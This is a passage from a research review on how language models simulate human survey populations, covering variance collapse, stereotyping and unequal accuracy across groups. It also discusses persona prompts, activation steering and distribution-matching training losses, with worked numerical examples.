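# Correcting representational skew in language-model simulations of human populations

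## What does it mean for a simulated population to be skewed?

A survey estimates what a population thinks by questioning some of its members. Surveys have become harder to run as costs rise and fewer people agree to take part, and since 2022 researchers in political science, marketing and computer science have tried a substitute. They describe a person to a language model, have the model answer the questionnaire as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. Most call this silicon sampling. The simulation's target population is the real people whose answers it should reproduce. A group's response distribution is the share of the group that gives each possible answer to a question.

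A simulated population is skewed when its distribution of responses differs systematically from the real population's. Chance differences between two surveys of the same country shrink as the samples grow, but skew remains however many simulated answers a researcher collects, so a large sample from a skewed simulation gives a precise but wrong estimate.

### How a language model answers a questionnaire

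A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It produces text by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating. To simulate a survey response, a researcher gives the model a description of the respondent, followed by the question and its lettered options, and treats the text the model produces next as the answer.

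Researchers usually turn single answers into a distribution by sampling repeatedly. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, drew thirty simulated respondents from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for each of the 2,012 people in the Singapore sample of the World Values Survey. They did this once with a few questions per call and once with all the questions in a single call. The single-call version cost half as much and was no less faithful.

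Researchers can also get a distribution without sampling answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took the probabilities that a model assigned to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text, dropped every other continuation and rescaled the rest to sum to one, so a single query gave a whole distribution. Researchers can also ask the model for the percentages directly, as *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) did for twenty groups of Americans and 84 policy questions.

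These routes can give very different results in the same model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution in one call, it returned 70 and 30. With real opinion questions, fifty repeated calls also gave identical answers for 57% of the pairings of a described person with a question. Treating each call as an interview with a new person therefore relies on random variation that hardly occurs.

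Skew depends a lot on whether the simulation uses a base model or a post-trained model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, most of it from the internet. It treats a half-finished questionnaire as a document to continue, and its estimate of how such documents go on draws on the work of many different writers. Post-trained models, such as chat assistants, are base models that companies have trained further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. This training pushes the model towards the one response a rater would like best, which suits a request for a recipe but not an opinion question, which has a spread of answers and no best one.

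### The first results

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced silicon sampling and gave a hopeful account of it. The study wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and measured how likely OpenAI's GPT-3 was to complete a sentence about that person's vote with the Republican's name. For 2012, the average probability was 0.391, against a real Republican share of 0.404 among the respondents. For 2016 it was 0.432 against 0.477, and for 2020 it was 0.472 against 0.412. In 2020, the simulated vote matched the real one for 97% of strong partisans, but this was an easy test because the backstories stated party identification. For independents who lean to neither party, it matched 53% of the time, little better than chance.

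Santurkar and colleagues used a broader set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to compare nine models with the general public and with 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's answers were. Describing a group in the prompt brought most models' answers slightly closer to that group's, but removed none of the disparities between groups.

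The third early paper, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), found that simulated answers varied far too little. ChatGPT took the role of 7,530 real respondents and rated parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average. But for the difference between how partisans rate their own party and the other one, the standard deviation was 16.1 in the simulation and 31.4 among people. A researcher who planned a study from the simulated figures would conclude that 33 respondents were enough, but based on the human data, the study would need almost ten times as many. The same prompt also gave a different distribution in July 2023 than in April, because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

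The hopeful and sceptical results conflict less than they seem to. For a choice between two candidates, the average determines the whole distribution, but a simulation can match the average on a hundred-step scale and still get the rest of the distribution wrong.

### Four kinds of skew

In the simplest kind of skew, the average of the simulated answers differs from the real population's average. For example, GPT-3's simulated vote for 2020 was six points too Republican, which is a mild skew.

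The most consistent finding in the field is variance collapse, which means that simulated answers vary less than real people's answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large comparison of people with their "digital twins", simulations each built from detailed data on one person. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Variance collapse also occurs in newer models. Lam and colleagues got moderately accurate averages for Singapore from GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, but still found too little variation in opinion.

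Stereotyping is harder to see because the total variance of the answers can look realistic. That variance comes from differences between and within groups, and a simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups while losing those within them. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as high diversity across groups with low diversity inside each.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, wrote descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, based on each person's recorded attributes, and had two models answer fifteen attitude questions from the descriptions. The attributes account for 0.192 of the variance in the real people's answers. As a fraction of the same human total, they account for 0.617 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total variance, calculated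 from their figures, is about 0.89 of the human total, so comparing total variance alone would reveal little wrong. But the variance that the attributes don't account for is about 0.27 for Gemini, against 0.81 for people. The simulated respondents mostly give the answer typical of their profile, whereas real people who share a profile disagree a great deal.

Lastly, a simulation can reproduce some groups less accurately than others. All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested did poorly for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Gong and colleagues found larger errors for conservatives than for moderates, but hardly any difference by race or gender after controlling for the question. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work on Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged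 35 to 44. A score for the whole population almost inevitably hides this skew, because a small group has little effect on the total however badly the model simulates it.

A simulation free of all four could still get the answers right overall but combine them in ways that no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured this fault in six models.

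### Where the skew comes from

One cause of skew is who wrote the training text. Argyle and colleagues express an unprompted model's distribution of votes as the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V | B) × P(B), where V is a vote and B is the voter's background. P(V | B) is how people of a given background vote, and P(B) is how common that background is. In a model, P(B) reflects the people who write on the internet, who are not representative of the electorate. Silicon sampling corrects the mix of people by replacing that P(B) with the backgrounds of a representative survey sample.

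The method does not change P(V | B), so it works, as its inventors said, only if the model has that distribution right. If few widowed people of 80 wrote anything that reached the training text, the model's predictions of how they answer rest on something else, perhaps on what other people write about them. Even a perfectly representative set of backstories will then carry any error in those predictions into the result, weighted by the group's share of the population.

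Post-training is the other cause. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were similar to one another and came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. Those groups resemble the workers whom OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers, hardly any of whom were 65 or older. The resemblance only suggests a link, because the data behind the commercial models are not public. One of these models also typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which tended to be the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, its answers on approval of Joe Biden were nearly unanimous.

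The evidence on post-training is better for the loss of spread, because Jang and colleagues could follow it stage by stage. They had models draw from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured the share of probability placed on the wrong option, where 0 is perfect. The error for OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate version, was 0.236 in the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on examples of instructions and good responses, 0.411 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

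Further training on ordinary text did not cause this harm. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of non-instruction text scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-following version scored 0.540. The gap between base and post-trained models also appeared in Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers describe no reinforcement learning from human feedback. So the cause is broader than rewarding models for pleasing raters. Teaching a model that each prompt has one good response seems to be enough. Simulating coins and dice is very different from simulating opinions, and the base models also did poorly on the harder targets, but the effect was in the same direction in every model family compared.

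Some of the collapse comes from giving a best guess for each profile, which reduces variance whatever kind of model makes the guess. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest's answers had 0.72 of the human variance, and the language models' answers had between 0.67 and 0.85. In the European figure above, a person's recorded attributes account for 0.192 of the variance in answers. A predictor that returned the true average for every profile would therefore keep only 19% of the human variance, even though it made no mistake about any group. Part of the remedy is to stop requesting best guesses, which helps with spread but doesn't correct a group average that the model has wrong.

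### Putting a number on the difference

Most survey answers have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a measure of skew should account for it. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the truth than one that always answers "not at all". Measures that only compare the options one by one give both models the same score. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. It measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one response distribution into the other.

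Suppose that people divide over four ordered options 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the model's answers divide 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent. The running totals from the left are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for the people and 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98 for the model (both reach 1 at the last option). The gaps between them, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, are the amounts that must cross each of the three borders between neighbouring options. They sum to 0.58. The largest possible sum is 3, when all the people choose the option at one end and all the model's answers fall at the other, so dividing by three gives 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1.

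In this example all the probability moves in one direction, so the sum of 0.58 is also the difference between the two averages, 2.00 and 1.42. A model that always picks the second option has an average of 2.00, which is exactly right, but its gaps are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and its distance is 0.267. By the Wasserstein distance, this model is worse than the first one, whose average is too low but whose answers have some spread.

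We need a baseline to judge whether a distance of 0.193 is good or bad. A predictor that knows nothing about the group could guess 25 percent for each option, and here that uniform guess is 0.167 from the people's answers. The model's distance of 0.193 is larger, so it did worse than the uniform guess.

At the other end of the scale, even human data can't be expected to reach zero. Chance alone would make two random samples of 500 people from this same population differ by about 0.02 on average, and two samples of 100 by nearer 0.05. A simulation this close to the survey is as good as a repeat of it, and any smaller distance is luck or overfitting. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that training on survey answers cut the distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best earlier methods. A cut of that size could remove most of the avoidable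 error or only turn a useless predictor into a mediocre one, depending on where the starting distance lay between the two ends of the scale.

### Right patterns, wrong spread

Moon, Kim and colleagues built such reference points into the design of *Beyond Averages* (June 2026). They used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. In it, 52 people in their twenties imagined a week's grocery shopping under twelve promotions for instant noodles and said whether they would buy any, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs. The researchers then used ten models to simulate the same people's answers under the same promotions.

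The best model matched human brand choices closely. Its pattern of choices across brands and promotions correlated at 0.957 with the human pattern, and its distributions were closer to the human ones than those of any reference predictor. The prompts included each person's brand preferences as percentages, which must have helped. The models could also choose not to buy noodles at all, but four of them bought every time.

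The simulated population lacks spread in the number of packs. The distances in the table are in packs because a count has no fixed maximum to divide by.

| Predictor | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| All human answers pooled, same for every promotion | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.425 | 1.467 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.726 | 1.810 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.901 | 1.968 |
| Human average for each promotion, no spread | 0.000 | 2.665 |
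| Uniform guess | 4.481 | 4.623 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human distributions of the ten models, but it was still more than twice as far from them as a predictor that ignores the promotions. Qwen3-VL-8B had half of Gemini's error in the average but a worse distribution, so a researcher who compared averages would have picked the wrong model. The other nine models' scores were closer to the score of the predictor with no spread than to that of the pooled human answers, and two of them did worse than that predictor. Having the models reason before they answered made the fit worse. Moon and colleagues suspect that a written justification commits the model to one answer.

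Some of these results are specific to the noodle study. The promotions barely changed people's answers, which makes the pooled distribution hard to beat, and 52 young Koreans are a small sample to generalize from. The pooled distribution also requires the human data that a simulation is meant to replace. Still, the study clearly shows that a model can track how preferences shift between conditions while losing the variety among people.

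### Added information or rearranged information

The faults above need different corrections. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 of the Pew questions in two ways. The share of probability on the wrong options fell from 0.46 when they collected answers from simulated individuals to 0.22 when they asked for the percentages directly. The second method supplied no new facts about Americans. It drew on a usable estimate of the spread of answers that the model already had.

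When a group has written little and nobody has surveyed it, the model's picture of that group comes from other people's writing. Sharper prompts or better sampling will reproduce that picture more faithfully, but they can't supply information the model never received. We should therefore ask whether each correction method adds information about the missing people or rearranges what the model already holds. A good score on a well-surveyed group can't settle this, because rearrangement may be all that group needed. The difference shows only with groups that left little text, and there are usually few human answers from those groups to check against.

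## Can describing a person in the prompt correct the skew?

Persona steering means making a model answer as a described person or group. Researchers usually do this through the prompt, and sometimes by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs. Both methods take little compute because neither retrains the model. How much skew they remove depends mainly on where the description comes from.

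### Five kinds of description

The shortest description is a demographic label. For example, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to simulate an answer from a group of Democrats. A first-person biography, used for voters in the earliest silicon samples, puts several recorded attributes into sentences. A generated life story adds a childhood, jobs and habits that a language model invents. The two richest kinds contain a real person's own views, either as answers to earlier questions or as the transcript of a long interview.

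The same survey question can look very different under two of these. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, used a World Values Survey question about whether university matters more for boys. One respondent was a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education. With a demographic label, the prompt might be:

> Answer as a man with a middle level of education. Is a university education more important for a boy than for a girl? Choose strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree.

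With earlier answers (made up for this example), it might be:

> You are a man with a middle level of education. You agreed that men make better political leaders than women do. You disagreed that husbands and wives should share the housework equally. Is a university education more important for a boy than for a girl? Choose strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree.

The real man agreed, but a model that had only his demographic details answered "strongly disagree", on the grounds that he valued education equally for both sexes. Earlier answers like these would make his view much easier to infer, but a researcher can include them in the prompt only after someone has questioned him.

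### Descriptions without the person's own views

In the early tests on Pew's questions, naming a group in the prompt brought most models slightly closer to that group's views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested two label formats on reward models, which score answers during post-training. One format told the model to portray a member of the group. The other imitated a survey by placing a question about the person's background, with its answer, before the opinion question. Neither format reliably brought the scores closer to the target group's views, and most models did better with no label at all. Chat models may behave differently, although reward models are used to train them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work on persona prompts and similarly concludes that they can shift the answers a little, but that the answers often still don't represent the group.

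*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used short biographies to simulate musical taste. It described each of the 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural residence, and asked language models which of seventeen genres that person liked to listen to. GPT-4.1 answered thirty times for each description, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 fifteen times each, which gave 554,940 simulated respondents.

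Real people liked 24% of the genres on average. Simulated respondents liked 46% when generated by either GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek R1, and 40% when generated by Claude. The largest error was for folk music, which 19% of real people liked, compared with 82% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents.

The associations between simulated tastes were also wrong. For each of the 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues calculated how strongly liking one was associated with liking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated associations had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.06). The association between country and bluegrass was 0.33 among people and 0.80 in the simulation, and for blues and classic rock it was 0.40 among people and 0.04 in the simulation. The averages over all pairs were similar (0.247 and 0.264), so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

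In a 2024 experiment by Suhong Moon and others, rich backstories brought response distributions closer to human ones. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result, but its own tests suggest that a full profile can easily obscure the effect of a single trait.

Zhou and colleagues measured a trait's effect by changing one attribute in the prompt and comparing the log odds of two answers, log(P(A)/P(B)), which is 0 when both are equally likely. Suppose a model picks the risky option 60% of the time for a risk-tolerant persona and 40% of the time for a cautious one. The log odds are 0.41 and −0.41, so the effect is about 0.81. In base models, a trait placed inside a long generated profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. A reduction that large would shrink the difference in the example from 20 percentage points to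 between 0.4 and 2. The other details may change what the trait implies, or one sentence may have little influence in a long prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the model's arithmetic.

Persona effects also carry over badly from one setting to another. Zhou and colleagues studied 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. For each pair, they estimated how much post-training multiplied each attribute's effect, then tested these multipliers on 45 new questions. In two of the seven pairs, separate multipliers for each attribute and type of task predicted the new effects reliably better than one multiplier for everything. But in 40 of 42 transfers, multipliers from a different pair, even after rescaling, predicted effects less well than a single multiplier fitted to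 the new pair. After the prompt's wording changed, relearning the multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did less harm. Researchers should therefore revalidate a persona prompt after switching models or rewording it.

### Does a persona retrieve what people wrote about the group?

The main objection to persona steering is that describing a person may lead the model to repeat what others wrote about that person's group rather than what its members think. If so, simulations should exaggerate the group differences that people talk about and miss those that contradict common beliefs about the group.

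The musical tastes mostly fit this prediction. The table gives percentage-point differences in the share who like a genre, after adjusting for the other recorded attributes. Each simulated figure is the human difference plus the bias that Ma and colleagues estimated.

| Genre and comparison | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway, women minus men | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Country, women minus men | +5.4 | +0.8 |
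| Bluegrass, white minus non-white | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| Reggae, white minus non-white | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Pop, white minus non-white | +7.5 | −16.5 |
| Gospel, white minus non-white | −12.9 | −6.1 |

Women in the survey liked country music more than men did, but the simulation nearly removed this difference. Among real people, income had no detectable link with liking classical music, but richer simulated respondents clearly liked it more. Gospel is an exception because the simulation halved a real racial difference that matches the stereotype. Most simulated respondents liked gospel whatever their race, which probably left little room for a gap.

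Ma and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text in which people call opera elite and hip-hop young, but which contains few records of what a representative sample of people listens to. They expect simulations to do better on subjects that people argue about, such as politics, than on habits that people rarely describe. Their design can't test this explanation. The excess of liking may instead come from post-training, which rewards agreeable answers.

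The study also gives a reason to doubt that simulation fails only for groups who write little. The simulated tastes matched those of individual white respondents slightly less well than those of non-white respondents, and those of richer and better-educated people less well than those of poorer and less-educated people. Only the gender result went in the expected direction, with women harder to match than men.

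In small models, a persona may not even produce the stereotype. If stereotypes mostly exaggerate real differences between groups, a model that repeated them would at least get the direction of those differences right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on American survey questions, and the models got the direction right only 57 to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Choosing the model that responds most to a persona doesn't help, because the more responsive version was the worse simulator in six of eight comparisons. Adjusting the spread of its answers with human data removed most of that disadvantage, but this can't change which group scores higher on a question.

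### What a person's own answers add

The best reply is that the objection applies only to descriptions that leave out the person's own views. If the prompt includes enough of the person's opinions, the model can infer the missing one from the others and doesn't need to rely on a group average.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested this with a survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The prompt gave five demographic facts about a respondent and that person's answers to 28 questions. The models then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28. For example, they predicted how much a person cared about the presidential election from answers about turnout and attention to the campaign. Each question had about 600 usable respondents.

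| Method | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics alone | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

Demographics were almost useless for predicting individuals in this study, which is evidence against relying on labels and short biographies. The best language model scored 5.5 points above the 46.6% achieved by giving everyone the most common answer. That baseline is fair because the prompt also stated how the whole population had answered, so the models could have matched it without using anything about the individual. No run gave the language models only demographics, so the study can't isolate what the 28 answers contributed. The random forest shows that those answers held more information than the language models used, although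 the forest also trained on about 960 people's answers to the target questions.

The largest failure was on the question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The language models averaged 23.3% correct, against 56.1% for the random forest, even though the prompt included answers about national identity and the pace of independence and unification. The study attributes the low score mainly to the question's eleven-step scale, but the random forest had to predict answers on the same scale. Safety training doesn't clearly explain the low score, because removing it helped one model on this question and hurt another.

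Interviews seem to work much better. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites work by Joon Sung Park and others, who gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as each interviewee. The model was 85% as accurate at matching people's answers as the people themselves were when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the model would have matched 68%. This is strong evidence that a model can use detailed information about a person, but the 85% isn't comparable with the raw percentages from Taiwan.

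Real answers can also improve the description of a group. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used 5% of the survey data for each of 22 American groups to estimate how strongly the group's answers expressed particular values. On most of the demographic dimensions tested, a model prompted with this profile predicted the group's most common answer better than one prompted with the group's name. The test didn't cover the spread of opinions within each group.

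These results show that a model can do more than repeat stereotypes, but in each case real people supplied the extra information. If nobody has questioned a group, a researcher has no interview to put in the prompt, and one written by a model would be a generated life story.

### Asking for one answer or for percentages

Asking a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer can work better than simulating individuals, as it did for GPT-4o on Pew's questions. Meister and colleagues compared such stated percentages with the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters and with a string of thirty answers it wrote in a single response. Their questions covered American opinions, opinions in other countries, and interest in 235 books that 346 people had rated.

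Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to make one distribution match the other, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the answer options are.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of thirty answers | Probabilities of answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
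| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Guessing every option equally often gave an error of 0.363, so the letter probabilities were worse than a guess that ignores the group. Stated percentages had the lowest error for every model. Thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115 by chance alone, which accounts for part of the error in the middle column.

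The scores average two kinds of prompt, one of which included the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions, so they overstate how well a persona works without human data. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used persona prompts alone on the same three sets of questions. For six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stated percentages differed from the human answers by 0.288 on average. So the models have some information about the groups, but not much.

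Stated percentages match the spread of human answers better than letter probabilities do. Liu and colleagues measured spread on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where all options are equally common. On World Values Survey questions, human answers scored 0.766. Stated percentages were somewhat too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The most likely answer was about equally close to the human one under both methods.

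With no persona in the prompt, the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions. Its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. The match was a coincidence, because the model spread its percentages almost evenly over the options and Mongolians' answers are spread that way too. Any group with little text in the training data could get a misleadingly good score in this way.

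On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the answer to which three models assigned the highest percentage differed from the one they would most likely give when asked to choose. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the stated percentages and the distribution of the model's choices. Across six models and three question sets, this raised agreement on the most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but increased the distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell to tenth place. The average describes the model's behaviour better, but someone who wants to estimate a population's opinions should prefer the smaller distance.

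Percentages aren't enough if the simulated people have to act, talk to one another or answer a whole questionnaire. Meister and colleagues mention feeding the stated percentages to a random number generator, which would restore the spread of answers to each question. But drawing each answer separately would make a respondent's answer to one question unrelated to their answers to the others.

Yu and colleagues tried to get more variety while still simulating individuals. For each demographic feature of a person, their method has the model produce five claims about the question and summarise where the claims agree and conflict. The model is then given all the summaries and answers as that person. They tested three models on 100 people and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion.

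The answers became more varied, but not always closer to the real distribution. The Wasserstein distance was lower than with direct asking in five of the nine combinations of model and topic and higher in the other four. With GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.70 to 0.47 for religion but rose from 0.63 to 0.96 for politics. Accuracy for individuals stayed only slightly above chance. Asking for several viewpoints helps only if the model can produce them, and for half of the questions the claims all took the same side whatever the person's background. For example, every persona's claims supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places.

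### Changing activations instead of the prompt

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the activations, and find a direction that separates the two sets, such as the difference between their averages. While the model generates its answer, they add that direction to the activations at a chosen layer, giving h′ = h + αv, where h is the original list, v is the direction and α sets the strength.

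They then have to test whether the answers change, whether the text stays fluent, and whether a random direction of the same size has no effect. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, where Google's Gemma-3-27B chose between two tasks. They fitted a direction that predicted the model's choices, then added it to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other. Changing from strong steering against a task to equally strong steering towards it raised the chance that the model chose it from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect.

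This shows that steering can control a model's choices, but the experiment didn't involve the opinions of any human group. It also suggests that a direction may not represent the same thing for every persona. Steering along the same direction made a deliberately evil persona more evil, but didn't make the default assistant measurably more so.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) applied the method to voters. It used descriptions of 100 white voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters from the 2020 American National Election Studies to find a direction that separated the two groups' activations in a Llama model. It then steered the model along this direction at several strengths for 200 voters from the same survey. Without steering, the model gave the Democratic candidate 58% of the vote, the same share the voters reported. The share rose to 65% at strength 1, 73% at strength 2,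 99% at strength 4 and 100% at strength 8.

These runs were meant to find a safe steering strength, and the study settled on 1. They confirm that the direction changes votes, but give no evidence that it makes them more accurate, because the overall share was right before steering and got worse with every increase in strength. Adding the same direction to every respondent's activations also pushed their votes the same way, and at strength 4 they hardly disagreed. To show that steering corrects skew, a study would have to show that steered answers match the group's real response distribution better than answers produced with a simple label in the prompt.

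## What should a model be trained to match?

A training program gives the model a prompt and compares its output with a target. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the target. The choice of target largely determines whether simulated answers vary as much as human answers do.

Suppose 55% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question. If the training data contain only the group's most common answer, the loss is lowest when the model always says yes, so training moves it towards that. If the target is the whole distribution, the loss is lowest when the model says yes 55% of the time, so training corrects a model that says yes too often.

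Training on rewards has the same problem as training on a single answer. If raters approve of yes 55% of the time and of no 45% of the time, a model that says yes with probability q gets an average reward of 0.55q + 0.45(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1, so the model does best by always saying yes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards one outcome without removing its cause, which is maximising average reward.

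### The forward KL loss

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions option by option. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used its forward version to train models on polls of American groups. For one question and one group, the loss is

Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / m(a) )

where the sum runs over the answer options, p(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, and m(a) is the model's probability for it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all questions and groups.

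The loss is 0 when the model matches the people exactly. Because p(a) multiplies each term, the loss is largest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people give. In the example above, a model at 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.41 and a model at 99 to 1 has a loss of 1.39. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability of "no" approaches zero.

Reverse KL swaps p and m, so the model's probabilities multiply the terms. The same two models then have losses of 0.29 and 0.54, and a model that gives "no" zero probability has a loss of only 0.60. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL tends to make a model cover all the common outcomes, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on just one. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), the usual reinforcement learning methods for training reasoning models minimise reverse KL.

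Both versions are lowest at 55 to 45, so the direction matters only when the model can't match every target. It usually can't, because one model has to fit thousands of questions and groups. Suppose the model can't tell two equally large groups apart, and one splits 98 to 2 and the other 50 to 50. Forward KL is lowest at the average, 74 to 26. Reverse KL is lowest at 87.5 to 12.5, which cuts the minority to less than half its real share.

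Ordinary language-model training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log m(a) over the answers in the data. Cross-entropy differs from forward KL by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so the same model minimizes both. A researcher can therefore train on the exact percentages or on many copies of the question, with answers in proportion to their frequency. Suh and colleagues compared these options in Llama-2-7B, using about 500 questions from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions used in the early tests of whose opinions models reflect.

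| Training target | Wasserstein distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 |
| 50 copies, divided by frequency | 0.110 |
| 100 copies, divided by frequency | 0.107 |
| Exact percentages | 0.106 |

A uniform guess scored 0.178, so training on the most common answer achieved very little. Training on exact percentages scored slightly better than training on copies, but the difference may not mean much because it is smaller than the rounding error that Suh and colleagues calculate for copying. Exact percentages also need only one training example per question, instead of the 50 or 100 that copying needs. But copying is simpler when answers are long. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models to draw from given distributions, and to use exact targets it had to calculate the correct next-token probabilities after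 every possible beginning of an answer.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves that a low forward KL loss also guarantees roughly the right spread. It measures spread by the chance that two independent answers are the same. This chance is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for the people in the example and 1 for a model that always says yes. The difference between the model's chance and the people's can't exceed the square root of the forward KL loss, so a loss of 0.01 keeps it within 0.1.

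They then fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers from three surveys. Before training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers in three of the four models. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. This is good evidence that variance collapse isn't a fixed limit of language models. But the guarantee applies only where the loss is low, and nobody can measure the loss for a group without human answers.

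KL ignores the order of the options, so *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures error with the Wasserstein distance. Suh and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance as the training loss, and it brought the model about as close to human answers as forward KL did. They kept KL because it also works for unordered options.

The Wasserstein distance also penalises variance collapse only lightly. If people split 30%, 40% and 30% over three ordered options and a model always picks the middle one, the distance is only 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale, although 60% of the model's answers would have to change to match the human distribution. Liu and colleagues found that overconcentrated letter probabilities scored relatively better under this distance than under total variation, because the option the model favours is usually next to the most common human answer.

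### Training on differences between groups

Minimizing forward KL fits a model to the shares in the survey sample as if they were the true shares, so a model that matches them perfectly also reproduces their sampling error. If a group's true share of yes answers is 55%, the share in a sample of 15 people will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and in a sample of 350 by under 3.

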